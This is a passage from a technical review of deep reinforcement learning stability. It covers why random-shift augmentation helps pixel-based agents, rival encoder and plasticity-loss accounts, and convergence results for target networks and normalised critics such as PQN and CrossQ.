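If every update points the same way, the ratio is 1. Updates of +1, −1 and +1 add up to 1 but have a total size of 3, so their ratio is 3. The ratio was high when ResNet-18 learned from TD targets, but much lower when a four-layer network learned from TD targets or when ResNet-18 learned to classify photographs. Instability therefore needed both a large encoder and bootstrapped targets, which broadly supports the second condition of the visual triad.

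Cetin and colleagues, though, found gradients that stayed jagged in the same places over many batches, whereas Zhai found updates that kept reversing. The two results are compatible, since the first concerns the pattern across a feature map and the second concerns how filter weights change over time, and the networks were of very different sizes. But a layer that smooths across space would not obviously stop updates from reversing over time. Zhai cited A-LIX but did not test it on the larger network. DrQ and SVEA, which both rely on augmentation, did poorly with ResNet-18 on the driving task.

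The agent in those measurements was DeepMDP, which also learns to predict how the environment changes. The large encoder was therefore unstable even though the TD loss was not the only training signal. Zhai's remedy trains the large encoder on prediction tasks instead of the TD loss. A small set of added convolutions learns from the TD loss and passes on what it has learned about returns.

*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Oppliger, Stifter et al., 2026) supports the use of random shifts but casts doubt on some of the explanations for why they help. The study trained an agent to align crystals from X-ray diffraction patterns. The agent sees the pattern of spots as an 84-by-84-pixel image and rotates the crystal until it points in a target direction. The study compared DrM and SAC, each with and without random shifts, using the same encoder and five runs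 per version. Shifts substantially improved learning for both algorithms.

In this task, rotating the crystal slides the pattern sideways across the detector, so the agent needs to know where the spots are. Teaching it to ignore small displacements should help little and could do harm, so invariance is unlikely to explain why shifts helped. The rewards were also frequent and fairly large, with a bonus of 100 for reaching the target, so the third condition of the visual triad was largely absent, but shifts still helped.

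Oppliger and colleagues, citing Cetin and colleagues, attribute the improvement to smoother gradients in the encoder, but they did not measure any gradients. Their encoder does allow such smoothing, because its neighbouring patches are 4 pixels apart and a shift of up to 4 pixels can just reach the next position, roughly equivalent to a LIX radius of 1. A regularised critic head would explain the result equally well.

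Kim and colleagues tested whether random shifts keep the loss smooth by measuring its sharpness, the steepest curvature as the weights change, while agents learned to make a simulated dog stand. DrQ-v2's network had high sharpness even though every agent trained with random shifts, and its gradients and weights grew very large. Cetin and colleagues had found that shifts removed the peaks in the encoder's loss surface on Cheetah Run, but they tested this after a few thousand updates on a small, fixed dataset. Shifts were not enough to keep the network stable on the harder dog task over a full training run.

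## 2023 to 2024: the rival account based on plasticity loss

Random shifts improve learning even when the encoder is frozen, so part of their effect must be on the layers after it. Ma and colleagues offered an explanation in their study with the frozen ImageNet encoder, posted in 2023 and presented at ICLR in 2024. They argued that unreliable targets early in training cause plasticity loss in the critic head, meaning that it becomes less able to fit new targets as training goes on, and that shifts limit this loss. Their account places the problem in the layers that turn the encoder's features into values, rather than in the features themselves, as Cetin and colleagues had proposed.

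### Measuring the ability to learn

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, showed plasticity loss on a series of ordinary regression problems. They trained an agent on the Atari game Up'n Down for 200 million frames, saved its policy every 10 million frames, and estimated the actual returns from the states that each policy visited. They then trained a single network to predict the returns of each policy in turn. The network took longer and longer to reduce its error, even though the problems were closely related, while a network that started each problem from fresh random weights could fit every one.

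To measure plasticity during training, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, paused a DQN agent every 5,000 steps, copied its network and trained the copy on new targets:

target = a + sin(10⁵ × f(x))

Here f is another network with random weights, and a is the agent's average prediction. The large multiplier makes the targets vary almost randomly between inputs. The researchers trained each copy for 2,000 steps and averaged its final loss over ten choices of f. A rise in this loss during the agent's training means the agent's network has lost plasticity. In one typical case, the loss of copies taken late in training fell more slowly but did not level off at a higher value.

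This test is expensive, so Ma and colleagues used a cheaper measure, the fraction of active units (FAU). For a module with N units, where aₙ(x) is the output of unit n for input x:

FAU = (1/N) Σ 1(aₙ(x) > 0)

The term 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A ReLU unit receives no gradient while it outputs zero, so ordinary training cannot revive a unit that outputs zero for every input. Such a unit is called dead. Many units output zero for some inputs but not others, so the inactive fraction is only an upper limit on the share of dead units.

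A related measure is the dormant ratio, the fraction of units that are dormant. A unit counts as dormant if its average output divided by the average for its layer is below a threshold such as 0.1. If a layer has four units with average outputs of 0.6, 0.4, 0.02 and 0, the layer's average is 0.255. The third unit therefore scores 0.08 and counts as dormant, although it is still active on some inputs.

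Ma and colleagues acknowledge that FAU has limitations in convolutional networks. A filter is applied at every position in an image, so it can be silent almost everywhere and still respond somewhere. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) reports a supervised network that learned 500 image-classification tasks in a row. By the end, 90% of the units in its last hidden layer were dead, but no filter in its two convolutional layers counted as dead. The network scored 28.2 points below one trained from scratch. In another version of the network, 86% of the filters in the second convolutional layer were dead, but it scored only 6.8 points below one trained from scratch.

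FAU also misses some failures in fully connected layers. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) describes units that have become effectively linear. A ReLU unit whose weighted input is always positive outputs that input unchanged, so the network loses a nonlinearity, but FAU counts the unit as fully active.

Lyle and colleagues tested whether such statistics track plasticity. They trained 128 DQN agents on simple tasks built from image-classification datasets and recorded the number of dead units, the size and rank of the weights, and the rank of the features. Each statistic correlated positively with plasticity on some tasks and negatively on others, so none can be the general cause of plasticity loss. In their 2024 survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues also consider it unclear whether inactive units cause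 plasticity loss or merely accompany it.

### Resets and plasticity injection

The most direct remedy is to replace some of the weights. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, periodically gave the last layers of an agent's networks new random weights and kept the replay buffer, so that the new layers could learn from the stored experience. Two experiments on Quadruped Run, both with SAC learning from low-dimensional state, motivated the idea:

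- **Overtraining on early data.** The agent collected 100 steps, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained normally. It had not recovered after almost a million further steps.
- **Reusing a failed agent's data.** An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. A new agent that started with the failed agent's replay buffer learned quickly, so the data were adequate and the old network had been unable to use them.

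Resets also helped agents that learned from pixels. For DrQ, the researchers reset the last three of seven layers every 200,000 steps, which raised the average over the middle half of its control-suite results from 569 to 762. Both figures come from the best settings for each version.

Because a reset agent performs badly until it relearns, it also collects different data, and this makes the benefit hard to attribute to plasticity alone. The 2023 study by Nikishin and colleagues therefore introduced plasticity injection, which adds new weights without changing the predictions. It freezes the old head h and adds two identical copies of a new random head, h₁ and h₂, of which only h₁ trains. If z is the encoder's output, the prediction becomes:

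h(z) + h₁(z) − h₂(z)

If the old head outputs 3.0 and the new copies both output 0.4, the prediction is still 3.0, because the output of one copy is added and the other subtracted. If training raises h₁ to 0.9, the prediction becomes 3.5. The number of trainable weights stays the same, and the encoder continues to learn.

The method helped distinguish plasticity loss from other problems in Double DQN agents on Atari. The agent had stopped improving on both Phoenix and Assault, but an injection doubled the final score on Phoenix and made no difference on Assault. Progress on Assault depended on an action that had not mattered earlier in the game, so the researchers attributed that plateau to poor exploration.

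### Ma and colleagues' case against the critic head

Ma and colleagues trained DrQ-v2 with and without random shifts and with and without resets, using five runs per version. Resets consistently improved scores by a large margin when shifts were absent, but with shifts they helped slightly at best and sometimes lowered scores. Shifts alone also beat resets alone, and on Cheetah Run they beat six other remedies, including weight decay, layer normalisation and a replacement for ReLU. The researchers inferred that agents without shifts suffer from plasticity loss and that agents with shifts largely avoid it.

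They also repeated the overtraining experiment with image input, making 100,000 updates on 2,000 early steps. The overtraining severely slowed later learning without shifts but did much less harm with them.

To find out which part of the agent loses plasticity, they tracked the FAU of the encoder, actor and critic head separately. With shifts, the critic head's FAU recovered early in training to nearly the level of an untrained network, but without shifts it stayed much lower. The encoder's FAU changed in a similar way with and without shifts, and so did the actor's. This suggests that the loss is in the critic head, but it does not show that the encoder keeps its plasticity, because FAU is unreliable for convolutional layers.

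Ma and colleagues also found that shifts still helped when the agent used a frozen ImageNet encoder. They concluded that shifts do not work mainly by improving the encoder's features, and that poor features are not the main reason for slow learning.

They then used plasticity injection to test the actor and the critic head. On Walker Run, injecting either module changed nothing in agents that had used shifts from the start. Other agents trained without shifts for the first million steps and with them afterward. Injecting the critic head at the switch greatly improved their learning, and tests on Cheetah Run and Quadruped Run supported the same conclusion. Turning shifts on late had not rescued agents by itself, so the new critic head seems to have made the difference.

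This is the strongest evidence against a purely encoder-based explanation, because these agents kept the encoder they had trained without shifts. However, the encoder continued learning after the injection, now with shifts and with gradients from a new head, so it may have been damaged and then recovered.

Ma and colleagues call this early failure catastrophic, but they consider a slow decline in the critic head's FAU later in training benign. By then the critic is approaching the correct values for its one task and needs to change less.

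### Changing the replay ratio during training

The replay ratio is the number of updates per environment step. A higher ratio should let an agent learn more from the same data, but it often lowers scores. Ma and colleagues found that as the ratio rose, the fraction of active units in the critic head fell further early in training. At a ratio of 4 it did not recover, even with random-shift augmentation. Klein and colleagues say that high replay ratios amplify plasticity loss but do not cause it, since standard Double DQN agents with low ratios suffer from it too.

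If the danger is greatest early on, an agent can start with a low ratio and raise it later. Ma and colleagues proposed Adaptive RR, which starts the ratio at 0.5 and checks the critic head's FAU every 50,000 steps. It raises the ratio to 2 when FAU changes by less than 0.001 between checks. The table gives average scores over five runs after two million steps. All runs used shifts. ReDo resets only dormant units.

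| Task | Ratio 0.5 | 0.5 with resets | Ratio 2 | 2 with resets | 2 with ReDo | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 828 | 799 | 793 | 885 | 873 | 880 |
| Walker Run | 710 | 648 | 709 | 749 | 734 | 758 |
| Quadruped Run | 579 | 593 | 417 | 511 | 608 | 784 |

The adaptive schedule made the largest difference on Quadruped Run, where it scored 784, compared with 579 and 417 at the fixed ratios. The five runs on that task switched ratios at different times, between 550,000 and 1.2 million steps. On the other two tasks, resets at a ratio of 2 did about as well as the adaptive schedule. On 17 games from Atari 100k, the adaptive agent averaged 55.8% of the human level, compared with 42.3% for a ratio of 0.5 and 35.1% for a ratio of 2.

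The table also shows that resets can help even with augmentation when the replay ratio is high enough. With shifts, resets lowered the scores on two of the three tasks at DrQ-v2's default ratio of 0.5 but raised all three at a ratio of 2. Shifts seem to protect an agent from plasticity loss only up to a certain replay ratio, which may explain why resets improved DrQ in the 2022 study even though DrQ already used shifts.

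The schedule's success doesn't show that plasticity loss is the cause, because fewer early updates would also limit self-overfitting in the encoder. The rule reacts only to FAU levelling off, so it would also raise the ratio for a critic head whose FAU had stalled at a low level.

### Two frozen encoders with different results

The encoder account and the plasticity account conflict most directly over frozen encoders. In Cetin and colleagues' offline experiment, freezing a successful agent's encoder nearly removed the need for shifts, but in Ma and colleagues' online experiment, freezing an ImageNet encoder did not.

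Cetin and colleagues compared frozen and trainable encoders on unaltered images, while Ma and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and compared shifted with unaltered images. Both results could hold if freezing the encoder prevents much of the damage and shifts still help the critic head. The ImageNet experiment does not show how an agent with a trainable encoder and no shifts would have performed.

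The encoders also differ in their pre-training. An encoder from a successful Cheetah Run agent has learned which features of those images predict reward, and training on shifted images made its features smooth. An ImageNet encoder learned to classify photographs of objects. It may keep visual detail that is irrelevant to running while losing some information about joint positions, which would make it easier for the critic head to memorise noise. Cetin and colleagues' frozen random encoder reached about half the return of the best version, which also suggests that the quality of fixed features matters.

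A frozen encoder can even cause units in the next layer to die. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) examines this in Atari agents that use PPO, an on-policy method. If an encoder's outputs are far from zero compared with how much they vary, a unit in the next layer tends to be on for every screen or off for every screen, and a unit that is always off cannot learn. Pong's bright, nearly constant background produces such outputs. When Norton subtracted the game's average screen from every image, 59 to 63 of the layer's 64 units stayed alive, compared with 3 to 6 on the original screens. The agents then reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none did in 50 million steps without the subtraction.

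The same subtraction kept more units alive in Breakout but did not clearly improve the scores. DrQ-v2 is probably less prone to this problem, because it subtracts half the pixel range from its images and normalises the features after the encoder. Still, Norton's results show that freezing an encoder does more to an experiment than remove the encoder's learning.

Cetin and colleagues' critic started with a fresh head and only had to learn the values of one random policy from a small, fixed dataset. An online agent has to keep revising its value estimates as its policy improves, which is when a loss of plasticity would matter most. Good fixed features may therefore be enough for the first stage of learning but not for a full run.

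### What each account explains

The encoder account better explains why the same critic head succeeded offline when given low-dimensional state, and why even a frozen random encoder beat one trained on unaltered images. It also predicted that smoothing the encoder's gradients could replace random shifts, and A-LIX then used smoothing in their place. Changes to the encoder alone would be less likely to help so much if the critic head's loss of plasticity were the only problem.

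Plasticity loss better explains why replacing only the last layers helps, why shifts help a frozen encoder, and why adding shifts late doesn't help a failed agent recover unless it also gets a new critic head. It also explains why SAC agents failed after too many early updates on low-dimensional state, even though they had no image encoder.

Cetin and colleagues' critic fitted its targets almost perfectly, whereas a network that has lost plasticity struggles to fit new ones. These could be two stages of one process, in which the critic first fits its own noise and then cannot adapt when better targets arrive. Ma and colleagues cite Cetin and colleagues for the claim that early targets are far from the true values, so the two groups largely agree on how the problem starts, but they disagree about where in the network the damage persists.

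The encoder and critic are also less separate than the dispute suggests. The fully connected layer that takes DrQ-v2's feature maps as input belongs to the critic, but the jagged gradients in Cetin and colleagues' account reach the encoder through it. Norton cites research on enlarged Atari agents that found a large share of the dormant units in the corresponding layer, and fewer dormant units when pooling made the layer's input smaller. Ma and colleagues would see damage in this layer as a critic failure, but it would also harm the encoder in the way Cetin and colleagues describe.

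One way to test which account is right would be to train DrQ-v2 online, without random shifts, with a frozen encoder from an agent that had already mastered the same task. The agent should learn almost normally if the encoder account is right, but adding shifts should still make a large difference if the plasticity account is right.

A second experiment could extend Ma and colleagues' injections, which covered only the actor and the critic head, to the encoder. Researchers could start with an agent that had failed without shifts, inject new capacity into the encoder, the critic head, both or neither, and continue training with and without shifts. Training every version on the same stored data would rule out differences in exploration. Lyle and colleagues' random targets would measure plasticity better than FAU because they directly test the ability to learn.

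### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work on harder tasks has weakened the claim that shifts are enough to preserve plasticity. Kim and colleagues found that DrQ-v2's network on the dog task had a sharp loss and a high share of dormant units, despite the shifts. Their redesigned network, V-Simba, had few dormant units. The network from another agent, MR.Q, had even fewer, and its features were at least as varied, yet it earned lower returns. Of the measures they tracked, the sharpness of the loss matched the ranking of the methods most consistently.

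Measures based on a unit's output also work less well in newer networks. In *Measure gradients, not activations!*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained BRO-net, which has residual connections and layer normalisation, on three dog tasks with image input. Resetting dormant units did not restore the network's ability to learn. On the Dog Walk task, these resets often missed units that received little gradient and replaced others that were still learning. Liu and colleagues instead score each unit by the size of its gradient relative to its layer's average. Resets based on this score improved results for several algorithms on MuJoCo and the DeepMind Control Suite.

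Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, enlarged the encoder and critic of MR.Q separately. MR.Q's encoder learns by predicting rewards and future states, while its critic learns from the TD loss. With residual connections and layer normalisation, the encoder kept performing well as it grew. Large critics with the same additions still deteriorated under ordinary training, but did better when they used only some of their connections and changed which ones during training.

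Those experiments suggest that the TD loss makes a module fragile, but they used low-dimensional state, so they do not settle the question for agents that learn from pixels. In DrQ-v2, the TD loss trains both the encoder and the critic head, so both could be vulnerable.

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects plasticity loss with the original deadly triad. It treats Q-value divergence as one possible cause of severe plasticity loss, because fitting targets with a large mean is known to be especially damaging. If so, Q-value estimates that grow too large could leave the network less able to learn even after they return to a plausible range.

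## 2023 to 2026: why target networks and normalised critics are stable

Agents used target networks for years before researchers could say when these networks prevent divergence. From 2021 onwards, researchers proved that several methods that use target networks converge, and others found that a critic with normalised layers can often train without one. Most of the proofs assume fixed features or a very simple network, so they apply only indirectly to agents that train an encoder from pixels.

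### A penalty on the weights

Return to the two-state example, with the agent updating only state 1 and a frozen weight w⁻ supplying the target, 2γw⁻. Add an ℓ2 penalty, which charges the agent for large weights, with strength η. Training then minimises:

(2γw⁻ − w)² + ηw²

The minimum is at w = 2γw⁻/(1 + η), so each copy multiplies the weight by 2γ/(1 + η) instead of 2γ. The weight shrinks once η exceeds 2γ − 1, which is 0.98 for γ = 0.99.

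Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, turned this idea into a convergence theorem for linear approximators. Their target weights follow the trained weights slowly, and the algorithm pulls either set back if it leaves a large ball around zero, which should rarely happen. Because the target hardly moves, the trained weights are solving an ordinary least-squares problem with a penalty. Both sets of weights converge with probability one to the solution of:

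(A + ηI)w = b

A and b are the matrix and vector of the linear TD update, and I is the identity matrix. The solution differs, sometimes greatly, from the TD solution, where Aw = b. In the earlier case, where leaving state 1 gives a reward of 1 and state 1 gets 4% of the updates, A is −0.0008, b is 0.04 and the true values are 1 and 0.

| Penalty η | Weight w | Estimates for states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
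| 0 | −50 (training diverges from it) | −50 and −100 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 200 and 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.81 |
| 1.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 and 0.06 |

A penalty of 0.001 is enough for convergence, but the estimates are absurd. Larger penalties give sensible values in this example because they pull the weight towards zero, which is close to the best possible fit. The theorem excludes such absurd cases by requiring the features to be small relative to √η, which here means an η of at least 1.28.

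Zhang and colleagues also bound the error of the final estimates, a guarantee that the unpenalised solution lacks. Their bound scales linearly with η and with the rarest state–action pair's share of the data raised to the power −2.5. If that share is 1%, the second factor is 100,000, so the bound mainly shows that the error has some limit.

In the two-state example, ordinary TD with the same penalty and small steps also stabilises without a frozen target once η exceeds 2γ − 1. Slow targets matter more for the proof, because they separate the regression problem from the movement of its targets. This let Zhang and colleagues cover Q-learning, where the target contains a maximum, with a behaviour policy that changes during training.

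### When freezing the target is enough

In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) asked what the frozen copy achieves when no penalty that changes the solution is added. They treat an agent with a target network as a compromise between two algorithms. An agent that copies its weights after every update is doing ordinary TD learning, and one that fits the frozen targets as well as it can before each copy is doing fitted policy evaluation. Real agents fall in between, copying their weights after some number k of updates.

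With one weight and a linear approximator, the compromise has an exact formula. Let C be the average squared feature and f the factor by which a complete refit multiplies the weight's error. After k updates of size α on one frozen target, the error has been multiplied by:

f + (1 − αC)ᵏ (1 − f)

As k grows, the second term shrinks and the update approaches a complete refit. A target network therefore helps if the refit is stable and ordinary TD is not. In the two-state example the refit itself is unstable, with f = 1.98, so no choice of k makes learning stable.

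In Baird's star problem, by contrast, the features can represent any set of state values, so a complete refit reproduces the targets exactly. Each outer estimate becomes 0.99 times the central estimate, and the central estimate becomes 0.99 times itself, so all of them shrink. When Fellows and colleagues tested this with a step size of 0.01, the weights diverged if the agent copied them every 1, 5 or 10 updates and converged if it waited 500 or more. With exact expected updates on the seven-state version, the weights start to converge at about 80 updates per copy. Convergence is still slow at 500 updates per copy, where the estimates eventually shrink by about 1% per copy and so need some 30,000 updates to halve.

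The general theorem covers non-linear approximators and off-policy data, under these conditions:

- The agent draws its training steps independently from a fixed distribution.
- The updates change smoothly with the weights, and their noise has a finite variance.
- In a region around the solution, the loss on frozen targets curves upwards in every direction, with curvature between two positive limits.
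- A complete refit brings the weights closer to the solution.

If the step size is also small enough, training converges for some finite k, the number of updates per target-network copy. Fellows and colleagues illustrate the formula with a case in which a complete refit shrinks the error to at most 0.85 of its size, a single TD update can multiply it by 1.5, and the step size α is 0.1. The theorem then requires 28 updates per copy if the lowest curvature is 1, and 275 if it is 0.1, because flat directions take longer to fit.

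With a constant step size, which practitioners use, the weights approach the solution at a steady rate and then keep fluctuating around it, less so when the step size is smaller. If the step size instead decays towards zero, as in most convergence proofs, the target network makes no difference to stability. With tiny steps, k updates on a frozen target amount to one ordinary TD update that is k times larger, so if TD diverges, the version with a target network does too.

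Neural networks usually violate the positive-curvature condition because some directions in weight space leave every output unchanged. Even the star problem violates it, since it has eight weights for seven states, but training still converges.

When the refit is unstable, Fellows and colleagues propose penalising the distance between the trained and frozen weights, and adding further terms that also leave the TD solution unchanged. They conclude that tuning α and k then ensures stability "regardless of the MDP, sampling regime, or function approximator" (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of an environment). The two-state example contradicts this. A distance penalty of strength 1 gives a refit of (1.98 + 1)/2 = 1.49 times the frozen weight, and stronger penalties bring the factor closer to 1 but never below it. The other terms do not help, because any penalty that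 vanishes when the trained and frozen weights are equal leaves a refit factor of 1 + 0.98/H, where H is the curvature of the penalised loss. The factor is above 1 whenever H is positive, and when H is negative the updates move away from the refit. Zhang and colleagues' penalty avoids this instability only because it changes the solution.

### Linear Q-learning with periodic and soft targets

Fellows and colleagues analysed the evaluation of a given policy. In June 2026, *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) analysed Q-learning, where the greedy policy inside the target can change at every copy. Each policy has its own matrix, and the error is multiplied by a sequence of these matrices. Lee measures stability with the joint spectral radius, the fastest growth rate that any such sequence can produce. If it is below 1, the error shrinks to zero whatever order the policies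 come in. If it is above 1, this guarantee fails, but a particular run may still converge.

The analysis uses expected updates, a constant step size below a limit set by the features, and no penalty or projection. It compares periodic copying with two extremes. Ordinary linear Q-learning copies the weights after every update, while projected Q-value iteration refits completely before each copy. If the joint spectral radius of the complete refit is below 1, every sufficiently long copying period converges to the exact solution. If the radius is above 1, the convergence guarantee fails for all sufficiently long periods, even if ordinary Q-learning is stable. Lee leaves intermediate periods open, since they can fail when both extremes are stable or succeed when neither is.

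A target network can make a stable update diverge. Suppose state 2 in the two-state example has the feature −2 instead of 2, and the agent still updates only state 1. Ordinary TD is stable because a positive w produces a negative target, so each update moves w towards zero. Fitting w fully to a frozen target multiplies it by −1.98, so w changes sign and grows in magnitude each time. With α = 0.1, w converges if the agent copies it to the target network every 10 updates and diverges if it copies it every 11.

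Soft updates move the target a fraction β of the way towards the trained weights after every step. Lee proves that they converge for small enough β if the complete refit is stable, and for β close to 1 if ordinary Q-learning is stable. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the modified example the refit is unstable, but soft updates still converge for every β above 0 because the target moves gradually and never takes the full step that overshoots.

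Lee also gives exact rates for a lookup table in which every update covers all entries. Over a period of m updates, the worst-case error shrinks by the factor:

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)ᵐ

At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, copying the weights to the target network after every update removes 0.1% of the error per update. Copying them every 100 updates removes 1% of the error per 100 updates, which is ten times slower. Researchers mean this slowdown when they say that target networks slow learning, and it is a reason to look for other ways to stabilise training.

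### How layer normalisation bounds the update

Layer normalisation offers such an alternative. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, proved that it can make TD learning converge without a target network, provided that the layer is wide and the weights carry a small penalty. They study a critic with one hidden layer:

Q(x) = wᵀσ(LN(Mx))

Here x is the state and action, M and w are weights, and σ is an activation function. LN subtracts the mean of the layer's k units from each unit, divides by their standard deviation (with a small constant ε added to the variance to avoid division by zero), and then divides by √k. The squared outputs sum to the variance divided by the variance plus ε, so the output vector's length never exceeds 1, however large M or x becomes.

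In the two-state example, suppose two hidden units hold the values (1, −1) in state 1 and (2, −2) in state 2. Normalisation turns both into about (0.71, −0.71), which removes the factor of 2 that drove the divergence. The estimates for the two states are then equal, so the target for state 1 is 0.99 times its own estimate, and the estimates shrink with every update. The network in this example can also no longer tell the states apart, which does no harm only because both are worth zero. A larger layer could still separate them by the pattern of its activity.

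The general proof looks at how the expected update changes when the weights move a little in some direction v. Training is stable if the change always opposes the movement, as a positive definite A ensures in the linear case. Let g be the resulting change in the current estimate, and g′ the change in the next state's estimate. The test quantity has two parts, and their sum must be negative:

off-policy part = average of (γg′g − g²)

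non-linear part = average of (TD error × curvature of Q along v)

As in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's proof, on-policy data keep the off-policy part negative, but with off-policy data g′ can be much larger than g. Completing the square shows how bad this can get:

γg′g − g² = γ²g′²/4 − (g − γg′/2)² ≤ γ²g′²/4

In an unnormalised network, g′, the change in the next estimate for a unit change in the weights, has no upper limit. It is 2 in the original two-state example, so the off-policy part is at most γ², or 0.9801, which is close to the penalty of 0.98 that stabilised the example. With layer normalisation, a change of length 1 in the last-layer weights can change the next estimate by at most L, the steepest slope of σ. The off-policy part is then at most γ²L²/4, or about 0.245 for L = 1, whatever the policies or data. Adding a last-layer penalty just above that level makes this part negative.

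Increasing the layer's width k shrinks the remaining terms in the off-policy bound. The contribution of the hidden weights M falls in proportion to 1/k and the non-linear part in proportion to 1/√k, so halving the non-linear part takes a layer four times as wide. With the penalty on w and a very small one on M, training converges beyond some finite width, which the theorem does not specify.

Several of the assumptions differ from common practice. The activations must have smooth first derivatives, which allows tanh and GELU but not ReLU. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, and the step sizes must decay. Ordinary layer normalisation also does not divide by √k. Without this division, the output would have a length of up to √k, and the last layer would need a penalty that grows with its width. Like Zhang and colleagues' method, the penalty shifts the solution towards zero, so Gallici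 and colleagues advise using it sparingly.

They tested the theorem on Baird's star problem, where layer normalisation with a small penalty prevented divergence. Most of the effect came from normalisation, and the penalty alone made little difference. In all their other experiments, layer normalisation alone was enough.

### PQN on Atari

Those experiments used PQN, a parallelised Q-network that drops both the target network and the large replay buffer. The agent plays many copies of a game at once, collects a short stretch of play from each, trains on it in small batches and then discards it. Its targets are λ-returns, computed backwards from the end of each stretch:

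R = r + γ[ λR′ + (1 − λ) max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here R′ is the return computed for the next step. Running the games and the network on one graphics processor makes this very fast and avoids storing tens of gigabytes of old screens.

On Atari-10, a set of ten games chosen to predict the median score over the full suite, PQN achieved a higher final score than PPO and trained for 1 hour per game instead of 2.5. It also outscored Double DQN, with and without prioritised replay, after the same number of frames, using 780,000 updates instead of 12.5 million. On all 57 games, with three runs each, PQN needed another 100 million frames, or half an hour, to match the median score of Rainbow. Rainbow is a DQN that combines many improvements and trains for about three days per game. PQN reached human level in 40 of the 57 games. It did worst on games that require careful exploration, which its occasional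 random actions rarely achieve.

Layer normalisation raised the Atari-10 scores substantially, as the theory suggests. But PQN also weakens two ingredients of the deadly triad by other means: off-policy learning and bootstrapping. Its data come from the current policy plus random exploration, so they are much closer to on-policy than a replay buffer of a million old steps. Gallici and colleagues stress that PQN is still off-policy, particularly at the start, when the agent acts entirely at random while learning about the greedy policy. PQN also uses λ-returns, which rely less on bootstrapping than one-step targets do. The best value of λ was 0.65, which bootstraps after about three steps on average, and it clearly beat one-step targets.

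Longer returns alone could not account for the stability, because at λ = 0.65 and γ = 0.99 the weights on later value estimates in the target still sum to about 0.97. A version of PQN with an ordinary replay buffer of one million steps reached the same final performance as the original, though it took about six times as long to train. In that test, at least, a normalised network without a target network could also learn from old data.

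The paper's comparison table lists convergence as a property of PQN but not of DQN or PPO. That claim goes beyond the theorem for the Atari agent, because the theorem covers a single wide hidden layer and the agent learns from pixels through several trained layers. No result shows that the whole network converges.

### Batch normalisation without a target network

Batch normalisation rescales each unit using its mean and variance over a batch of inputs, whereas layer normalisation uses the mean and variance over the units in a layer for a single input. Batch normalisation is common in image classification, but early attempts to add it to critics usually failed. *CrossNorm* (Bhatt, Argus and colleagues, 2019) traced these failures to a mismatch between two batches, since a critic computes its estimates from stored actions and its targets from the current policy's actions.

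Suppose a unit's average activation is 0 on the stored actions and 2 on the current policy's actions. Normalising each batch separately makes both averages 0, which removes the difference between them. Normalising the two batches together subtracts a shared mean of 1, so the averages become −1 and +1 before rescaling and the critic can still use the difference.

Shared normalisation kept DDPG stable on four MuJoCo tasks without target networks, whereas ordinary DDPG without them learned none of the four. Training was also stable with layer normalisation, but average scores were lower than with target networks. In a test on fixed data, subtracting the shared mean without rescaling was enough to prevent divergence.

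The two-state example shows why subtracting a mean can help. Suppose state 2 leads to itself and both states are updated equally often. The current states' features are 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5, and the next state's feature is always 2, so the mean over current and next states is 1.75. Subtracting it gives features of −0.75 and 0.25. This changes A from −0.47 to +0.37, which makes TD learning stable. In the 2019 experiments on the star problem, learning likewise converged whenever the mean gave the next states some weight, but came close to diverging when it gave them none.

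*CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) modifies SAC by removing its target networks, adding batch normalisation and widening the critic's layers. Each update passes the current and next state–action pairs through the critic in one batch, so both are normalised with the same statistics. In the paper's ablations, critics with ReLU activations and no normalisation diverged without a target network, but bounded activations or normalised features prevented this.

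CrossQ makes one update per environment step. Bhatt and colleagues compared it with REDQ and DroQ, which make 20 updates per step. Those methods control overestimation with an ensemble of critics or with dropout (randomly switching units off). Over ten runs on each of six MuJoCo tasks, CrossQ matched or beat them, except early in training on Ant. On Humanoid it scored substantially higher and trained in 35 minutes, while the others each took about 138. All six tasks provide low-dimensional state, and the evidence for the method is entirely experimental.

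This stability did not carry over to bodies that are harder to control. Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), in *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, tuned CrossQ on the DeepMind Control Suite and on MyoSuite, a set of tasks with simulated muscles. Results varied widely between runs. When the task was to make a simulated dog stand, CrossQ trained stably with one update per step but became unstable with five. Errors in the value estimates did not explain which runs failed, but the critic's weights grew much faster with more updates per step.

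Weight growth is easy to overlook in a normalised network, because doubling all of a layer's weights leaves the output unchanged. But the doubling also halves the gradient, so each update changes the weights by only a quarter as much relative to their size. As the weights grow, the network gradually stops learning, much as in the accounts of plasticity loss. Palenicek and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights of the critic's first two layers to a fixed length after every update.

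With this change, the agent trained reliably at five updates per step. Over 25 tasks, with ten runs each, it was competitive with BRO, a larger agent that makes ten updates per step and periodically resets its networks. Palenicek and colleagues also put target networks back because these improved stability on some of the control tasks, although batch normalisation had made them unnecessary on six MuJoCo tasks. These experiments also used low-dimensional state.

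### Values as classes

A critic can also change its loss instead of its layers. In *Stop Regressing* (2024), Farebrother and colleagues replaced the squared TD error with the loss that classifiers use. The critic divides the range of possible values into bins and outputs a probability q for each. Its value estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. The agent converts each TD target into probabilities p over the same bins and minimises the cross-entropy:

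loss = −Σ p log q

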